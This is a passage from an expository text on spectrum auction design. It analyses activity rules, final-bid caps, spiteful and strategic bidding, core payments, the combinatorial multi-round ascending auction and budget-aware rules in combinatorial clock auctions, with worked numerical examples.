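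If bidder 2 dropped out at 6 instead, she would still win B and pay 5, but bidder 1's payment would rise to 2. Her bids would fit a value of 6 for B, so no consistency rule could reject them. A bidder who wants to weaken a competitor can do so here without paying more, if she knows the allocation is settled. Baranov therefore suggests that the auctioneer publish only a combined measure of excess demand, which stays positive until the market would clear both with all bidders present and with any one of them removed.

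## Limits on sealed bids after the clock rounds

The auctioneer in a CCA relies on the final sealed round to learn the values that the clock rounds leave open, rather than running extra price paths or questioning bidders. In the sealed round, bidders name their own amounts instead of responding to announced prices, so the round needs its own limits.

Suppose a bidder who wants licence A bids instead for a rural licence B in every clock round. Nobody else wants B, so its price stays at 1, while the bidding on A stops at 20. If she could bid as she liked in the final sealed round, she could offer 50 for A and take it from the rival who was about to win it. Such sniping would defeat the purpose of the clock rounds. Ausubel and Baranov's *A Practical Guide to the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2017) describes the activity rules for this round as among the most critical practical decisions a regulator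 must make.

### Three limits on a final bid

Let p be the last clock prices, x the package the bidder asked for at those prices, and S(y) her final bid for a package y. Levin and Skrzypacz describe three limits on these bids:

- Clock bids stay binding. If she asked for a package during the clock rounds, her final bid for it can't be lower than what it cost then.
- Final bids must respect revealed preference at the last clock prices, so S(y) − S(x) ≤ p·(y − x) for every package y. This is the final cap.
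- Packages larger than x face a further, local limit. She gave up the extra units in earlier rounds, and she can't now offer more for them than the prices at which she gave them up.

When a bidder bids straightforwardly in a clock round, her choice implies a limit on how much more she values any other package than the one she chose. The final cap applies this limit to her final bids instead of her values. It restricts only the differences between bids, so she may raise S(x), her bid on her last clock package, as far as she likes, and the caps on her other bids rise with it. A bidder who has dropped out cannot do this, because her last package is the empty one, for which she bids zero. She can therefore bid at most the final clock price for any package.

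### Why the last clock allocation wins

If the clock rounds end with demand equal to supply for every item, the final cap settles who wins what. Let bidder i's last package be x_i, and consider any other way of dividing the items, in which she gets y_i. Her final cap gives

S_i(y_i) ≤ S_i(x_i) + p·(y_i − x_i)

Adding this up over all bidders gives

total bids for the new division ≤ total bids for the last clock allocation + p·(Σy_i − Σx_i)

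The packages x_i use up the whole supply, so the packages y_i can't contain more of any item in total. Prices aren't negative, so the last term is zero or less. No other division therefore has a higher total, whatever final bids bidders make within their caps. Ties are possible, so the guarantee is complete only if the rules break them in favour of the clock allocation.

The bidder who hid her interest in A illustrates the result. The clock ended with B at 1 and A at 20, so she can bid 50 for A only if she bids at least 31 for B. Her rival's bid for A is at least 20, so the bids for leaving B with her and A with him total at least 51. If he has left his bid for A at 20, he can bid at most 1 for B, so the bids for swapping the two licences total at most 51. Raising her bid for A further would require raising her bid for B by the same amount, so it wouldn't help her.

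The guarantee weakens if some items are unsold when the clock stops, which happens when several bidders give up an item in the same round. The last term in the inequality can then be as large as the total final clock price of the unsold items. Suppose the clock stops with A at 5 and B at 4, bidder 1 asking for A, and nobody asking for B. A bidder who has dropped out may still bid up to 9 for the pair, which beats bidder 1's 5. Bidder 1 can make sure she wins A by raising her bid for it above 9 and leaving her other bids unchanged. In general, a bidder has to add slightly more than the total final clock price of the unsold items to her final clock bid.

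This certainty matters most to companies that already depend on the spectrum for sale. When Ireland planned to award rights in the 900 MHz band, existing operators worried about business continuity. *Award of liberalised spectrum in the 900 MHz and other bands*, a report by advisers to the Irish communications regulator, ComReg, favoured a CCA on balance, but only with an activity rule that addressed this concern. It recommended a "relative cap" like the one in Denmark's 2.6 GHz auction, rather than the rules used in British CCAs until then.

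### The relative cap

A relative cap applies the idea behind the local limit to auctions that use eligibility points. Suppose a package y carries more points than a bidder had left at the end of the clock rounds. The auctioneer finds the round in which her points fell below the number that y requires. She could still have asked for y in that round, at prices p_s, but she chose x_s. Her final bid for y must therefore satisfy

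S(y) ≤ S(x_s) + p_s·(y − x_s)

The cap is "relative" because it rises and falls with her bid for x_s. That bid may have a cap of its own, which depends on her bid for a package she chose later, and so on until the chain reaches her last clock package.

A relative cap based only on the round in which a bidder's points fell does not guarantee that the last clock allocation will stand. Suppose items A, B and C carry one point each. Bidder 1 starts by asking for B and C. When A costs 10 and the other two cost 4 each, she switches to A, and her points fall from two to one. She stays with A until the clock stops, with A at 16 and B and C at 5 each. By then, bidder 2 is asking for B and C, and bidder 3, who wanted A, has just dropped out.

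| Limit on bidder 1 | Her highest bid for B and C, if she bids 16 for A |
|---|---|
| Relative cap, at prices (10, 4, 4) | 16 + 8 − 10 = 14 |
| Final cap, at prices (16, 5, 5) | 16 + 10 − 16 = 10 |

The clock allocation is worth 16 + 10 = 26 if bidders 1 and 2 leave their bids unchanged. Under the relative cap alone, bidder 1 could offer 14 for B and C. If bidder 3 offered 15 for A, the two bids would total 29, and bidder 2 would lose both the items he had last asked for. With the final cap, the same combination is worth at most 25. The final cap is tighter here because A's price has risen so much since bidder 1 chose it. In other cases the relative cap is tighter. For example, if a bidder drops item B from her package at a price of 5 and its price then rises to 8, she can still add only 5 for it under the relative cap.

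Ausubel and Cramton proposed tightening the relative cap used by Ofcom, the British regulator, by checking each final bid against the last clock bid and the bids from every round that reduced the bidder's eligibility and left her with too few points for the package. Ireland's draft rules also combined the two kinds of cap, which made them more complicated. The worked example of the activity rules and caps takes up more than 25 pages of ComReg's *Proposed multi band spectrum award draft information memorandum and draft regulations*.

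### What the rival pays

The caps can determine the allocation without determining the payments. Levin and Skrzypacz show this with two bidders who share one unit of a divisible good. Bidder 1 acts as if her valuation were V(x) = 2x − x²/2. Her marginal value would then be 2 − x, so at a price of p she asks for 2 − p, or for the whole unit if p is 1 or less. The clock stops at a price of 1.5, when she and her rival each ask for half a unit.

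Suppose she keeps her bid for the half unit at her clock bid of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Her final bid for the whole unit then has a minimum and a maximum.

- She asked for the whole unit at a price of 1, and that bid is binding, so she must bid at least 1.
- As the price rose from 1 to 1.5, she gave up the other half bit by bit, at an average price of 1.25. The local limit therefore lets her add at most 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, so she can bid at most 1.375.

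The rival's Vickrey payment is bidder 1's bid for the whole unit minus her bid for half of it. By choosing her bid for the whole unit, she can therefore make him pay anything from 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to 1.375 − 0.75 = 0.625. She wins half a unit whichever bid she chooses in this range, because the clock ended with demand equal to supply, and her own payment depends only on his bids. Core payments wouldn't prevent this, since with two bidders and these bids they equal Vickrey payments.

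If V is her real valuation, her truthful final bids would be 0.875 for the half unit and 1.5 for the whole, and the rival would pay 0.625. The local limit thus stops her from making him pay more than he would under truthful bidding. With the final cap alone, she could have bid 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 for the whole unit while leaving her bid for the half at 0.75, and he would have paid 0.75. The rules protect the seller much less against low payments. If she raised her bid for the half unit to 1 and left her bid for the whole at 1, the rival would pay nothing.

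*System and Method for Enhanced Clock Auctions and Combinatorial Clock Auctions* names two problems. "Missing bids" occur because bidders have little reason to submit final bids that affect only what others pay. "Overbidding" occurs when a bidder who wants her rivals to pay more submits high bids that she can calculate will never win.

### Filling in the missing bids

One proposed remedy is for the auctioneer to complete the bids himself, using the inequalities from the clock rounds. Those inequalities give both lower and upper bounds on a bidder's values, whereas the local limit and the final cap only limit how high she can bid for larger packages. When bidder 1 asked for the whole unit at a price of 1, she revealed that the second half was worth at least 0.5 to her. Because the price rose smoothly and her demand fell smoothly, her clock bids imply that it was worth exactly 0.625. The auctioneer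 can enter a bid of 1.375 for the whole unit on her behalf, and the rival then pays what he would have paid if she had submitted truthful final bids.

In practice, prices rise in steps, so the inequalities only limit a bidder's value to a range. If the price had gone from 1 to 1.25 to 1.5, with bidder 1 asking for 1, 0.75 and 0.5 units, the bidder's value for the second half-unit would be between 0.5625 and 0.6875.

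The range is much wider for packages that a bidder never asked for. In the earlier example, bidder 3 asked only for A and B together and dropped out at (6, 6). If bidder 3 bids 10 for the pair, the lowest consistent values for the single items are zero, and the winners pay 3 and 2. The highest consistent values are 6 each, and each winner would then pay 6. There is no basis in the clock record for choosing between these two sets of values.

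Ausubel and Baranov would rather change what winners pay. Under their proposal, the auctioneer would calculate, for each clock bid, the most the bidder could have to pay for that package if the round were the last one, given her rivals' bids and the activity rule. She would bid this amount instead of the full clock price, and pay it if she won. In the example, the rival's half unit costs 0.75 at the clock price, but under the local limit bidder 1 can't push his payment above 0.625, so he would bid and pay 0.625. Under the final cap alone, she could push his payment to 0.75, so he would get no discount. Ausubel and Baranov therefore expect these amounts to be closer to Vickrey payments under the full-consistency rule than under the rules then in use. Final bids would then matter mainly for the allocation, and bidders with limited budgets would have to commit less money.

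### Tight caps and loose caps

Tight caps limit how much the final sealed round can change the outcome. Ausubel and Baranov point out that bidders then have the greatest incentive to bid truthfully in the clock rounds, and that clock prices are most informative. But the same stability also leads to missing bids and overbidding. Ausubel and Baranov suggest that a designer who finds the link between the clock rounds and the outcome too strong could discount clock bids when choosing the winners, which would give final bids more scope to change the allocation.

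The original clock-proxy design let the auctioneer choose how tight the caps should be. In its final stage, each bidder reported her values to a software agent that bid for her. If she had asked for x_s at prices p_s during the clock rounds, the value she reported for any other package y had to satisfy

S(y) ≤ p_s·y + α[S(x_s) − p_s·x_s]

With α = 1, this is ordinary revealed preference. A higher α relaxes it in proportion to the profit the bidder claims on the package she chose. Suppose she asked for A at a price of 6 when B cost 5, and now reports that A is worth 10. She claims a profit of 4 on A, so with α = 1 she can report at most 9 for B. With α = 1.5 she can report up to 11, which lets her rank B above A, perhaps because she has learned something about B from her rivals' bids.

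This freedom makes the outcome less certain. Summing the relaxed constraint over all bidders shows that another division can now beat the last clock allocation, but by no more than (α − 1) times the total profit that the bidders claim on their last clock packages. An α slightly above 1 therefore lets bidders make small corrections and still protects any allocation that wins by a clear margin.

The activity rule in the clock rounds also affects how tight the caps can safely be. Suppose that bidder 1, who switched from B and C to A, values A at 18 and B and C together at 15. At the last clock prices of 16, 5 and 5, she would earn 2 on A and 5 on B and C, but she can't switch back because she has only one eligibility point left. The final cap is nevertheless calculated as if she had chosen A freely. If she bids her true value of 18 for A, she can bid at most 12 for B and C, which is 3 less than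 they are worth to her. Under the full-consistency rule, she could have switched back during the clock rounds, and the final cap would then have allowed her to bid both true values. A designer who keeps eligibility points therefore has a stronger reason to loosen the final cap.

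## Untruthful bids that pass the rules

When the clock rounds of a CCA end with demand equal to supply and winners make Vickrey payments, a bidder cannot change her own result with any bid the caps allow in the final sealed round, so she gains nothing by bidding truthfully. In *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, Levin and Skrzypacz (2014) analyze this case for two bidders sharing one unit of a divisible good. Truthful bidding is still an equilibrium, but they call it "rather tenuous" because each bidder must choose exactly the right final bids from a range of bids that all earn her the same payoff.

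### Low final bids

As in the earlier example of a divisible good, suppose both bidders have a marginal value of 2 − x. If both bid truthfully throughout, the clock stops at a price of 1.5 and each pays 0.625 for half a unit. If one bidder instead leaves her clock bids unchanged in the final round, her rival pays only 0.25.

If he foresees this, he will want more than half. She asked for x units at a price of 2 − x, so her clock bid for x units is x(2 − x). A share of y costs him her bid for the whole unit minus her bid for the 1 − y that she keeps:

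1 − (1 − y)(1 + y) = y²

His marginal cost at quantity y is therefore 2y and his marginal value is 2 − y, so his profit is highest when he buys two thirds of the unit, for about 0.44. To get that much he has to overstate his demand. When the clock stops at a price of about 1.67, he asks for two thirds of a unit but wants only one third at that price. His profit is 0.667, compared with 0.625 if he had bid truthfully and bought half the unit.

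She gets a third of a unit because he expected her low final bids, although they do not lower her payoff by the time she submits them. If his own final bids are as high as his clock record allows, she also pays 0.44, and no other clock bids would earn her more. Neither bidder can gain by bidding differently, so this is an equilibrium. Total value falls by about 1.6 percent, from 1.75 to 1.72, and the seller's revenue falls from 1.25 to 0.89.

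There is one such equilibrium for each way the bidders might resolve their indifference. For example, both may choose final bids midway between the lowest and the highest that their records allow. Each then asks for (3 − p)/2 units in the clock rounds instead of their true demand, 2 − p. The clock stops at a price of 2, and each bidder gets half a unit and pays only 0.375. The split is efficient because the bidders are alike, but the seller collects 0.75, and the final clock price is well above each bidder's marginal value of 1.5. If one bidder's marginal value were 2.5 − x instead, she should get 0.75 of the unit, but under the same strategies she would get 0.625, because overstatement on both sides pulls the allocation towards an equal split.

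These strategies don't require the bidders to know each other's values. Each bidder follows a fixed demand curve, which remains a best reply however high the rival's marginal value starts, as long as that value falls at the same rate. So an auctioneer can't expect uncertainty about rivals to restore truthful bidding.

Requiring final bids to be fully consistent with clock bids, in both directions, would restore truthful bidding. If prices rise smoothly, her clock bids reveal that she values the second half of the unit at 0.625, so she could not bid as if it were worth 0.25, and her rival would have no reason to overstate. Levin and Skrzypacz note that a rule of this kind would force consistent final bids in their model. In real auctions, clock bids reveal only a range of possible values, and a bidder can still bid the bottom of that range.

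### Bids that raise a rival's price

A bidder who is indifferent among her final bids may prefer those that make her rival pay more. Janssen and Karamychev (2013), in *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions*, give two reasons why telephone companies might have this preference. A competitor that has paid more for spectrum may find it more expensive to borrow for its network. Shareholders also have little to judge a bidding team by except what each company won and paid, so managers look bad if a rival got better spectrum for less.

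Theorists usually model this spite as a tie-breaker, so the bidder cares about raising her rival's payment only when two strategies earn her the same profit. Even this weak motive eliminates low final bids, because all bidders then bid as high as their earlier bids allow. Levin and Skrzypacz show that if bidders also follow fixed linear demand curves in the clock rounds, truthful bidding is the only equilibrium, though a spiteful bidder has reason to abandon her fixed curve.

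In one example, both bidders have a marginal value of 1 − x at quantity x. Under truthful bidding, the clock price stops at 0.5, and each bidder pays 1/8 for half a unit worth 3/8. Suppose one bidder instead asks for the whole unit until the price is just below 1, then drops to half.

1. By then her rival has cut his demand to almost nothing, so the clock stops with nearly half the unit unsold, and the caps no longer fix the allocation.
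2. Her clock bid of almost 1 for the whole unit stands. In the final round she raises her bid for half a unit to 5/8.
3. He bids his true value of 3/8 for the other half. The two bids total 1, slightly more than her bid for the whole, so each gets half a unit.
4. He pays her bid for the whole minus her bid for half, which is just under 3/8. She still pays 1/8, because her price depends only on his bids.

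The manoeuvre costs him nearly all his profit and costs her nothing, but it depends on his final bid. If he bid noticeably less than 3/8 for his half, the auctioneer would give her the whole unit, and she might have to pay as much as the unit is worth to her.

In a milder version, she asks for the whole unit until the price reaches 0.5 and then drops to half. The clock ends with demand equal to supply, so this version does not put the allocation at risk. Because she gave up the second half of the unit at a price of 0.5, the caps let her add 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4 for it in the final round. Her rival then pays 1/4, twice the truthful amount. To know when to drop, she must either watch total demand or have a good estimate of his values.

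Requiring full consistency does not stop this. A bidder who valued the good at a constant 0.5 per unit could have made the same clock bids, and the rule would even require her to bid 1/4 for the second half. The rule does block the final bids in the extreme version, since a bidder who wanted the whole unit at a price near 1 must value the second half at nearly 1/2, and final bids reflecting that value would win her everything. But she can reduce her demand to half a unit just before the price reaches 3/4. Her clock bids then imply a value of just under 3/8 for the second half, and he again pays almost his full value.

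### High bids on unwanted packages

Janssen and Karamychev work through an example with different items and three identical bidders. The auctioneer sells three blocks of spectrum in each of two bands, and a bidder may win at most three blocks in total. Each bidder values two blocks in band 1 and one in band 2 at 46.5, one block in band 1 and two in band 2 at 50, and one block in each band at 40. Other packages are worth nothing to her. Truthful clock bidding ends at prices of 7 and 5, with each bidder asking for one block in each band.

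Each bidder's Vickrey payment depends heavily on what the others do next.

| What the bidders do | Payment by each, for a package worth 40 |
|---|---|
| Submit no new final bids | 5 |
| Bid their true values | 16.5 |
| Bid as high as the caps allow on the larger packages they value | 18 |
| Do the same on packages of three blocks in one band as well | 23 |
| Also keep asking for the larger package for longer in the clock rounds | at least 39 |

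The caps make the high bids safe. A bidder can work out how much more her rivals could offer for other packages, and from this calculate a "knock-out" bid that is sure to win her last clock package. This bid is 18 if nobody bids for three blocks in one band and 23 if somebody might, both well below 40. Once everyone has bid that much for one block in each band, nobody can win a larger package, so everyone can safely bid the maximum for the larger ones. A sealed Vickrey auction has no caps from which to calculate a knock-out bid, so the same tactic would be much riskier there. Janssen and Karamychev (2016), in *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions*, conclude that the limits from the clock rounds assist spiteful bidding by ensuring that some bids above value cannot win.

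The last row of the table shows a prisoners' dilemma. Each bidder gains by prolonging the clock, because she can then raise her rivals' payments further, but when all three do so they keep almost none of their profit. This equilibrium is also risky, because a bidder offers about 60 for three blocks in a single band, which are worthless to her. If the three misjudge one another's bids, one of them may win such blocks and have to pay for them.

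Spending limits make the misjudgement more likely. Suppose the clock has run on in this way and each bidder can pay at most 35. If all three bid cautiously, offering 35 for one block of each and 40 for the two larger packages they value, each pays 10. One bidder can raise the others' payments to 22 by cutting her bid for the small package to 23, while still paying 10 herself. If all three try this, two of them win larger packages at prices of 36 and 40, which they cannot afford. The example assumes that bidders know one another's values exactly, which Janssen and Karamychev call a drastic simplification. Less certain bidders would have more reason to avoid this risk.

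### How a rival defends himself

A bidder who expects this tactic can protect himself by demanding less. Suppose marginal values are again 2 − x and his rival plays the mild version, holding out for the whole unit and then dropping to the share she wants. If he takes a share of y, the clock price stops at 1 + y, her marginal value for the rest, and her final bids make him pay that price on everything he wins.

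| Her final bids | What he pays for a share of y | His most profitable share |
|---|---|---|
| Clock bids left unchanged | y² | 2/3 |
| Truthful | y + y²/2 | 1/2 |
| Raised after holding out for the whole unit | y + y² | 1/3 |

He has the same incentive to reduce demand as in an auction where winners pay the clock price, so he does best to ask for half his true demand at every price. He then wins a third of the unit and earns 0.167. If he had bid truthfully, he would have won half the unit, paid 0.75 and earned 0.125.

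The good is again split into a third and two thirds, and about 1.6 percent of the total value is lost, but this time the seller loses revenue because the rival understates his demand. Revenue is 0.89 instead of 1.25, even though the spiteful bidder's tactic is meant to make her rival pay more. She wanted only to hurt him, but she also profits when he reduces his demand. If his final bids are as high as his record of reduced demand allows, she pays 0.44 for two thirds of the unit and earns 0.67, compared with 0.25 under truthful bidding. A bidder who isn't spiteful could therefore profit from a reputation for spite.

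Levin and Skrzypacz also consider two bidders who both behave this way. Both reduce demand, and when both are as aggressive as possible, they expect to pay the clock price for everything, so the CCA in effect becomes an ordinary clock auction. Janssen and Kasberger (2019), in *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction*, object that this model lets bidders reduce their clock demand and still submit final bids that the rules would permit only after high clock demand. When Janssen and Kasberger apply the rules strictly, they find equilibria in which bidders demand too much in the clock rounds instead of too little.

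### When efficient equilibria survive spite

Janssen and Kasberger keep spite as a tie-breaker and make each bidder's values private. In their main example, a bidder's marginal value is h − x, up to a choice of units, and only she knows h. They prove that the clock rounds cannot completely reveal both bidders' values in any efficient equilibrium. If they did, a weak bidder could ask for the whole unit for a while, then return to truthful bidding and use what she had learned about her rival to raise the price he pays. A strong bidder who foresees this would rather look like a weak one. Economists call this pattern the ratchet effect. It also occurs in employment, where a worker who reveals that he can produce more gets a higher target next year.

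The allocation can still be efficient if bidders reveal less during the clock phase. Suppose both bidders know h lies between 2 and 2.4. In one equilibrium, each asks for the whole unit until the price reaches 1.7 and then drops at once to her true demand, between 0.3 and 0.7 units. Bids are truthful from then on, and the clock stops as soon as the two demands fit within the supply. In the final round, both bidders submit true values for the shares they might win and add a high bid for the whole unit, which they expect to lose. Two bidders with h = 2 each pay 0.87 for half a unit worth 0.875.

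This construction works when the range of possible h is no wider than about 0.41. Once the range exceeds 1, the strongest possible bidder values the last bit of the good more than the weakest values the first, and no efficient equilibrium exists in which both bidders use the same strategy. When the clock passes the price at which the weakest bidder would have quit, a strong bidder now learns that she can safely raise her bid for the whole unit. Her rival keeps her from learning this by asking for less than he wants, which stops the clock early. The caps then prevent him from bidding his true values in the final round.

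The losses can be large. In one equilibrium for this case, with h starting at 1, a bidder can win only everything, half or nothing. When one bidder's h is slightly below 1.5 and the other's is slightly above, the stronger bidder wins the whole unit. This creates a value of 1, compared with 1.25 from an equal split.

A sealed Vickrey auction always has an efficient equilibrium with the same spiteful bidders, however uncertain they are. Without clock rounds, a bidder has to keep her bid for the whole unit low enough to lose even to the weakest possible rival, which limits how much she can raise his price. Clock rounds are supposed to make bidding easier by revealing information, but that information removes this limit. The full-consistency rule would not restore it. Janssen and Kasberger observe that bidders do not violate GARP in any of their equilibria, and expect most of their results to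 hold under a GARP-based rule. They prove their results for two bidders and one good, and say that many extend to more bidders.

### Core payments and a winner's own bid

All of these examples use exact Vickrey payments. Most CCAs charge more when Vickrey payments fall outside the core, which gives bidders a reason to misreport even if they are not spiteful and the auction is a single sealed round.

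In the earlier example with values of 8 for A, 7 for B and 10 for the pair, the winners' Vickrey payments are 3 and 2, and the nearest core payments are 5.5 and 4.5. If bidder 1 bids b for A, where b is between 3 and 10, her own Vickrey payment is still 3, but bidder 2's becomes 10 − b. Together the winners must pay 10, so the shortfall is b − 3, and the nearest-Vickrey rule splits it equally. Bidder 1 therefore pays

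3 + (b − 3)/2 = (3 + b)/2

Every dollar she takes off her bid saves her 50 cents. With a bid of 4 she pays 3.5, and bidder 2 pays 6.5. But bidder 2 has the same incentive to bid less and leave the other winner to pay more of the amount needed to outbid bidder 3. If he cuts his bid to 3 at the same time, their bids total 7 and bidder 3 wins both items.

A bidder can also gain by bidding above her value. Suppose bidder 1 bids her true 8 for A and also offers 14 for the pair, which is worth only 8 to her. The offer loses because the separate bids for A and B total 15. But without bidder 2 the auctioneer would accept it, so bidder 2's Vickrey payment rises to 14 − 8 = 6. The shortfall shrinks to 1, and bidder 1 pays 3.5 instead of 5.5. A selfish bidder therefore has a reason to make the kind of bid that a spiteful bidder makes under Vickrey payments. Janssen and Karamychev cite Goeree and Lien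 for a proof that bidding one's values is no longer optimal under core payments, and Beck and Ott for the result that bids both above and below value can be optimal.

Designers have proposed other ways to choose a point in the core. In a weighted version of the nearest-Vickrey rule, winners share the shortfall roughly in proportion to the size of what they win. Several theorists have used models of sealed auctions to argue that alternatives perform better than the nearest-Vickrey rule, but Ausubel and Baranov caution that these comparisons may not hold in an auction with clock rounds. No choice entirely removes the incentive to bid untruthfully, because when winners must pay more than their Vickrey payments, each winner's own bid helps determine how much more is needed.

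Reserve prices can also distort bidding. Early CCAs only required each winner to pay at least the total reserve price of her package. Suppose that A and B each have a reserve price of 5, a rival bids 10 for A, and nobody else wants B. A bidder who wins A alone pays 10. If she wins both, she gets B for free, because the 10 already covers both reserves. Ausubel and Baranov point out that a bidder may then gain by bidding above her value for some items. Australia, Canada and Britain later had the auctioneer enter each item's reserve price as a bid from a separate bidder, so that adding B in this example costs her 5.

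### Paying one's bid in a combinatorial auction

If trouble arises because losing bids set other bidders' prices, an obvious remedy is to have winners pay what they bid. Ausubel and Baranov's proposal to discount clock bids and then charge them in full is a step toward this. They accept that this would be the largest change they suggest to the CCA. In 2016, Danish regulators tried a different design, the combinatorial multi-round ascending auction (CMRA), which the consultancy DotEcon developed. Kasberger and Teytelboym's *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (2024) provides the first theoretical analysis of it.

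In each clock round of a combinatorial multi-round ascending auction (CMRA), a bidder names one package at the clock prices, called her headline demand, and may add bids for other packages at or below those prices. The auction ends when the auctioneer can maximise revenue by accepting exactly one bid from every bidder. Winners pay the amounts of their accepted bids, and there is no final sealed round.

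Kasberger and Teytelboym give an example with four identical lots and two bidders, each of whom values every lot at $30 and may win at most three. In a plain clock auction with truthful bids, each bidder asks for three lots until the price reaches $30 and then drops to zero. One of them gets three lots for $90, and the fourth goes unsold. In a CMRA, a truthful bidder adds bids that would earn her the same profit as her headline demand. At a clock price of $20, three lots cost $60 and earn her $30, so she also offers $30 for two lots and $0 for one. Selling two lots to each bidder now brings in $60, as much as selling three to one bidder, and the auction ends. All four lots sell, but the seller gets $60 instead of $90.

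Truthful bidding of this sort is an ex post equilibrium when extra units are worth at least as much as earlier ones and both bidders face the same cap on what they may win. If the caps differ even slightly, it is no longer an equilibrium. If one bidder in the example could win all four lots and bid truthfully for them, the auction would continue to $30 and she would earn no profit. By asking for only three, she would end it at $20 and earn $30. When extra units are worth less than earlier ones, truthful bidding is not an equilibrium even with equal caps, because each bidder prefers to let the other make the bids that end the auction. In that case there is another equilibrium, in which the bidders ask for too much and the stronger one wins more than she should.

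The additional bids also make collusion easy. In the first round, each bidder can keep her usual headline demand of three lots and add an offer of $0 for two. If both do so, the auction ends at once and they share the lots for nothing. If only one does, she can still go on bidding for three, because the activity rule applies only to headline demands. In an ordinary clock auction, she would have to cut her demand to two lots to make the same offer, and could not raise her demand again. Kasberger and Teytelboym propose that the activity rule treat additional bids like headline demands, so that an offer made to end the auction early limits the bidder's later bids. This stops bidders from attempting collusion without risk and preserves the other equilibria, but they may have to revise their bids on more packages as the auction goes on.

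## Truthful bids that the rules reject

The full-consistency rule never stops a truthful bidder who has quasi-linear utility and whose values stay the same throughout the auction. Its inequalities assume that a bidder could have paid for every package she passed over and that her values were the same in every round. A bidder who has a spending limit, or who learns during the auction what the items are worth, can therefore bid truthfully in every round and still produce a set of bids that doesn't fit any valuation.

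### A bidder who runs out of money

Harsha and colleagues describe a bidder who values one unit of item 1 at $7,500 and three units of item 2 at $3,000, but can spend at most $5,200. Suppose she has no use for fewer than three units of item 2.

| Prices of items 1 and 2 | One unit of item 1 | Three units of item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (5,000, 500) | costs 5,000, profit 2,500 | costs 1,500, profit 1,500 |
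| (5,500, 900) | costs 5,500, which she can't pay | costs 2,700, profit 300 |

She asks for one unit of item 1 in the first round and three units of item 2 in the second. Prices change by (500, 400) and her quantities by (−1, 3), so the dot product is −500 + 1,200 = 700. The pairwise rule allows at most zero, so the auctioneer rejects her second bid. He would also reject it under the full-consistency rule, which includes every pairwise comparison.

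The pairwise condition comes from adding two inequalities, one for each round. The first holds here because, at the old prices, item 1 earned her 2,500 and three units of item 2 would have earned 1,500. The second requires her new choice to be at least as profitable as item 1 at the new prices. It fails because her new choice earns 300 and item 1, which she can no longer afford, would earn 2,000. When prices only rise, any package she can afford now was also affordable earlier, so an honest bidder can violate only the second inequality.

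The full-consistency rule always leaves an active bidder with a legal bid, but her only legal bids here are for item 1, which she can't afford, and for a single unit of item 2, which is worthless to her. So she drops out, and the seller loses a bid of $2,700. If she had foreseen this, she could have pretended to prefer item 2 and asked for it from the start. The rule thus gives an honest bidder a reason to bid strategically.

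Spending limits are probably common in the auctions that use these rules. Harsha and colleagues point out that telephone companies have to raise money before a spectrum auction starts, and that US airlines, which might bid for landing slots, lost more than $35 billion between 2001 and 2005. Companies also set limits for the units that buy on their behalf. *Budget Constraints in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen, Karamychev and Kasberger, 2015) distinguishes hard budgets, which a bidder can't exceed, from soft ones, which senior managers may raise during the auction if they prove too small.

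### A rule that allows for a budget

Harsha and colleagues designed an activity rule for bidders with hard budgets. The auctioneer accepts a record if some valuation v and some budget B satisfy two conditions:

- Every package the bidder asked for cost no more than B when she asked for it.
- In every round, the package she asked for was at least as profitable under v as every other package in her record that cost no more than B at that round's prices.

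The full-consistency rule makes the same comparisons but also includes the packages she couldn't afford. Harsha and colleagues prove that the budget-aware rule is strong for bidders with a fixed budget.

The auctioneer doesn't know B, but he needs to test only the highest amount she has bid so far, which is the lowest budget that meets the first condition. Lowering B can remove comparisons from the second condition but never adds any, so any valuation that works with a higher budget also works with this one. The test is therefore a single linear program, no larger than the one for the full-consistency rule. In the bidding graph, the auctioneer ignores every arc to a package that would have cost more than this budget, then looks for negative cycles as before.

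In the example, the highest amount bid is 5,000. Three units of item 2 cost 1,500 in the first round, which is less than 5,000, so the comparison counts. It implies that item 1 is worth at least 3,500 more to her than those three units. In the second round, item 1 cost 5,500, which is more than 5,000, so the auctioneer makes no comparison and the record passes.

The same calculation bounds her budget. With a budget of 5,500 or more, she could have afforded item 1 in the second round. Her choice would then imply that item 1 is worth at most 2,800 more than three units of item 2, which contradicts the first round. Her budget must therefore be at least 5,000 and below 5,500. In general, the auctioneer can find the upper bound by testing only the package prices that occurred during the auction, because the set of comparisons changes only at those prices. A binary search over them requires solving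 only a few linear programs.

Harsha and colleagues suggest showing these bounds to the bidder after each round. She knows her own budget, but she may not have noticed that her bids now commit her to spending less than $5,500 for the rest of the auction.

That commitment becomes a problem if her budget is soft. Suppose her managers raise it to $6,000 after the second round, and prices move to (5,600, 1,000). Item 1 would earn her 1,900 and three units of item 2 would earn nothing, so she wants to bid on item 1 again. But a bid of 5,600 implies she could have afforded item 1 at 5,500, so the comparison from the second round counts again and the auctioneer rejects her bid. Harsha and colleagues considered letting the budget depend on the package, but this would give bidders much more freedom and make it harder to tell them what their bids imply about their budgets.

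### No rule is exact for both kinds of bidder

An honest bidder with a budget of $5,200 produced the record in the example, so a rule that is exactly right for bidders with budgets must accept it. But no valuation alone explains the record, so a rule that is exactly right for bidders without budgets must reject it. Therefore, no activity rule can be strong for both kinds of bidders.

Harsha and colleagues argue for this result with two items, A and B, whose prices rise by the same amount. A bidder who can afford either item has no reason to change her choice, but one with a budget may have to switch from the more expensive item to the cheaper one. In their example, a bidder has a budget of 2 and values A at 3 and B at 4. She bids straightforwardly when she asks for B at prices of 0 for A and 1 for B, and then for A when the prices reach 2 and 3.

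A quasi-linear bidder who valued B at exactly 1 more than A could bid this way, since she would be indifferent in both rounds, so their claim that none could is not quite right. Lowering B's second-round price from 3 to 2.5 removes the tie. A bidder without a budget who chose B in the first round must then strictly prefer it in the second, but a bidder with a budget of 2, who values A at 3 and B at 5, would still switch to A.

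The choice between the rules depends partly on what a bidder without a budget could do by pretending to have one. Parking on cheap items remains impossible when prices only rise. If the bidder who asked for ten rural licences at a total of 10 while licence A cost 20 later bids 50 for A, she reveals that she could have afforded A at 20. The auctioneer therefore still makes the comparison and rejects her bid. But parking on an expensive package becomes easier. Once its price exceeds her highest bid so far, she can switch to a cheaper package, however much that package's price has risen. She risks having to buy the expensive package if the auction stops before she switches.

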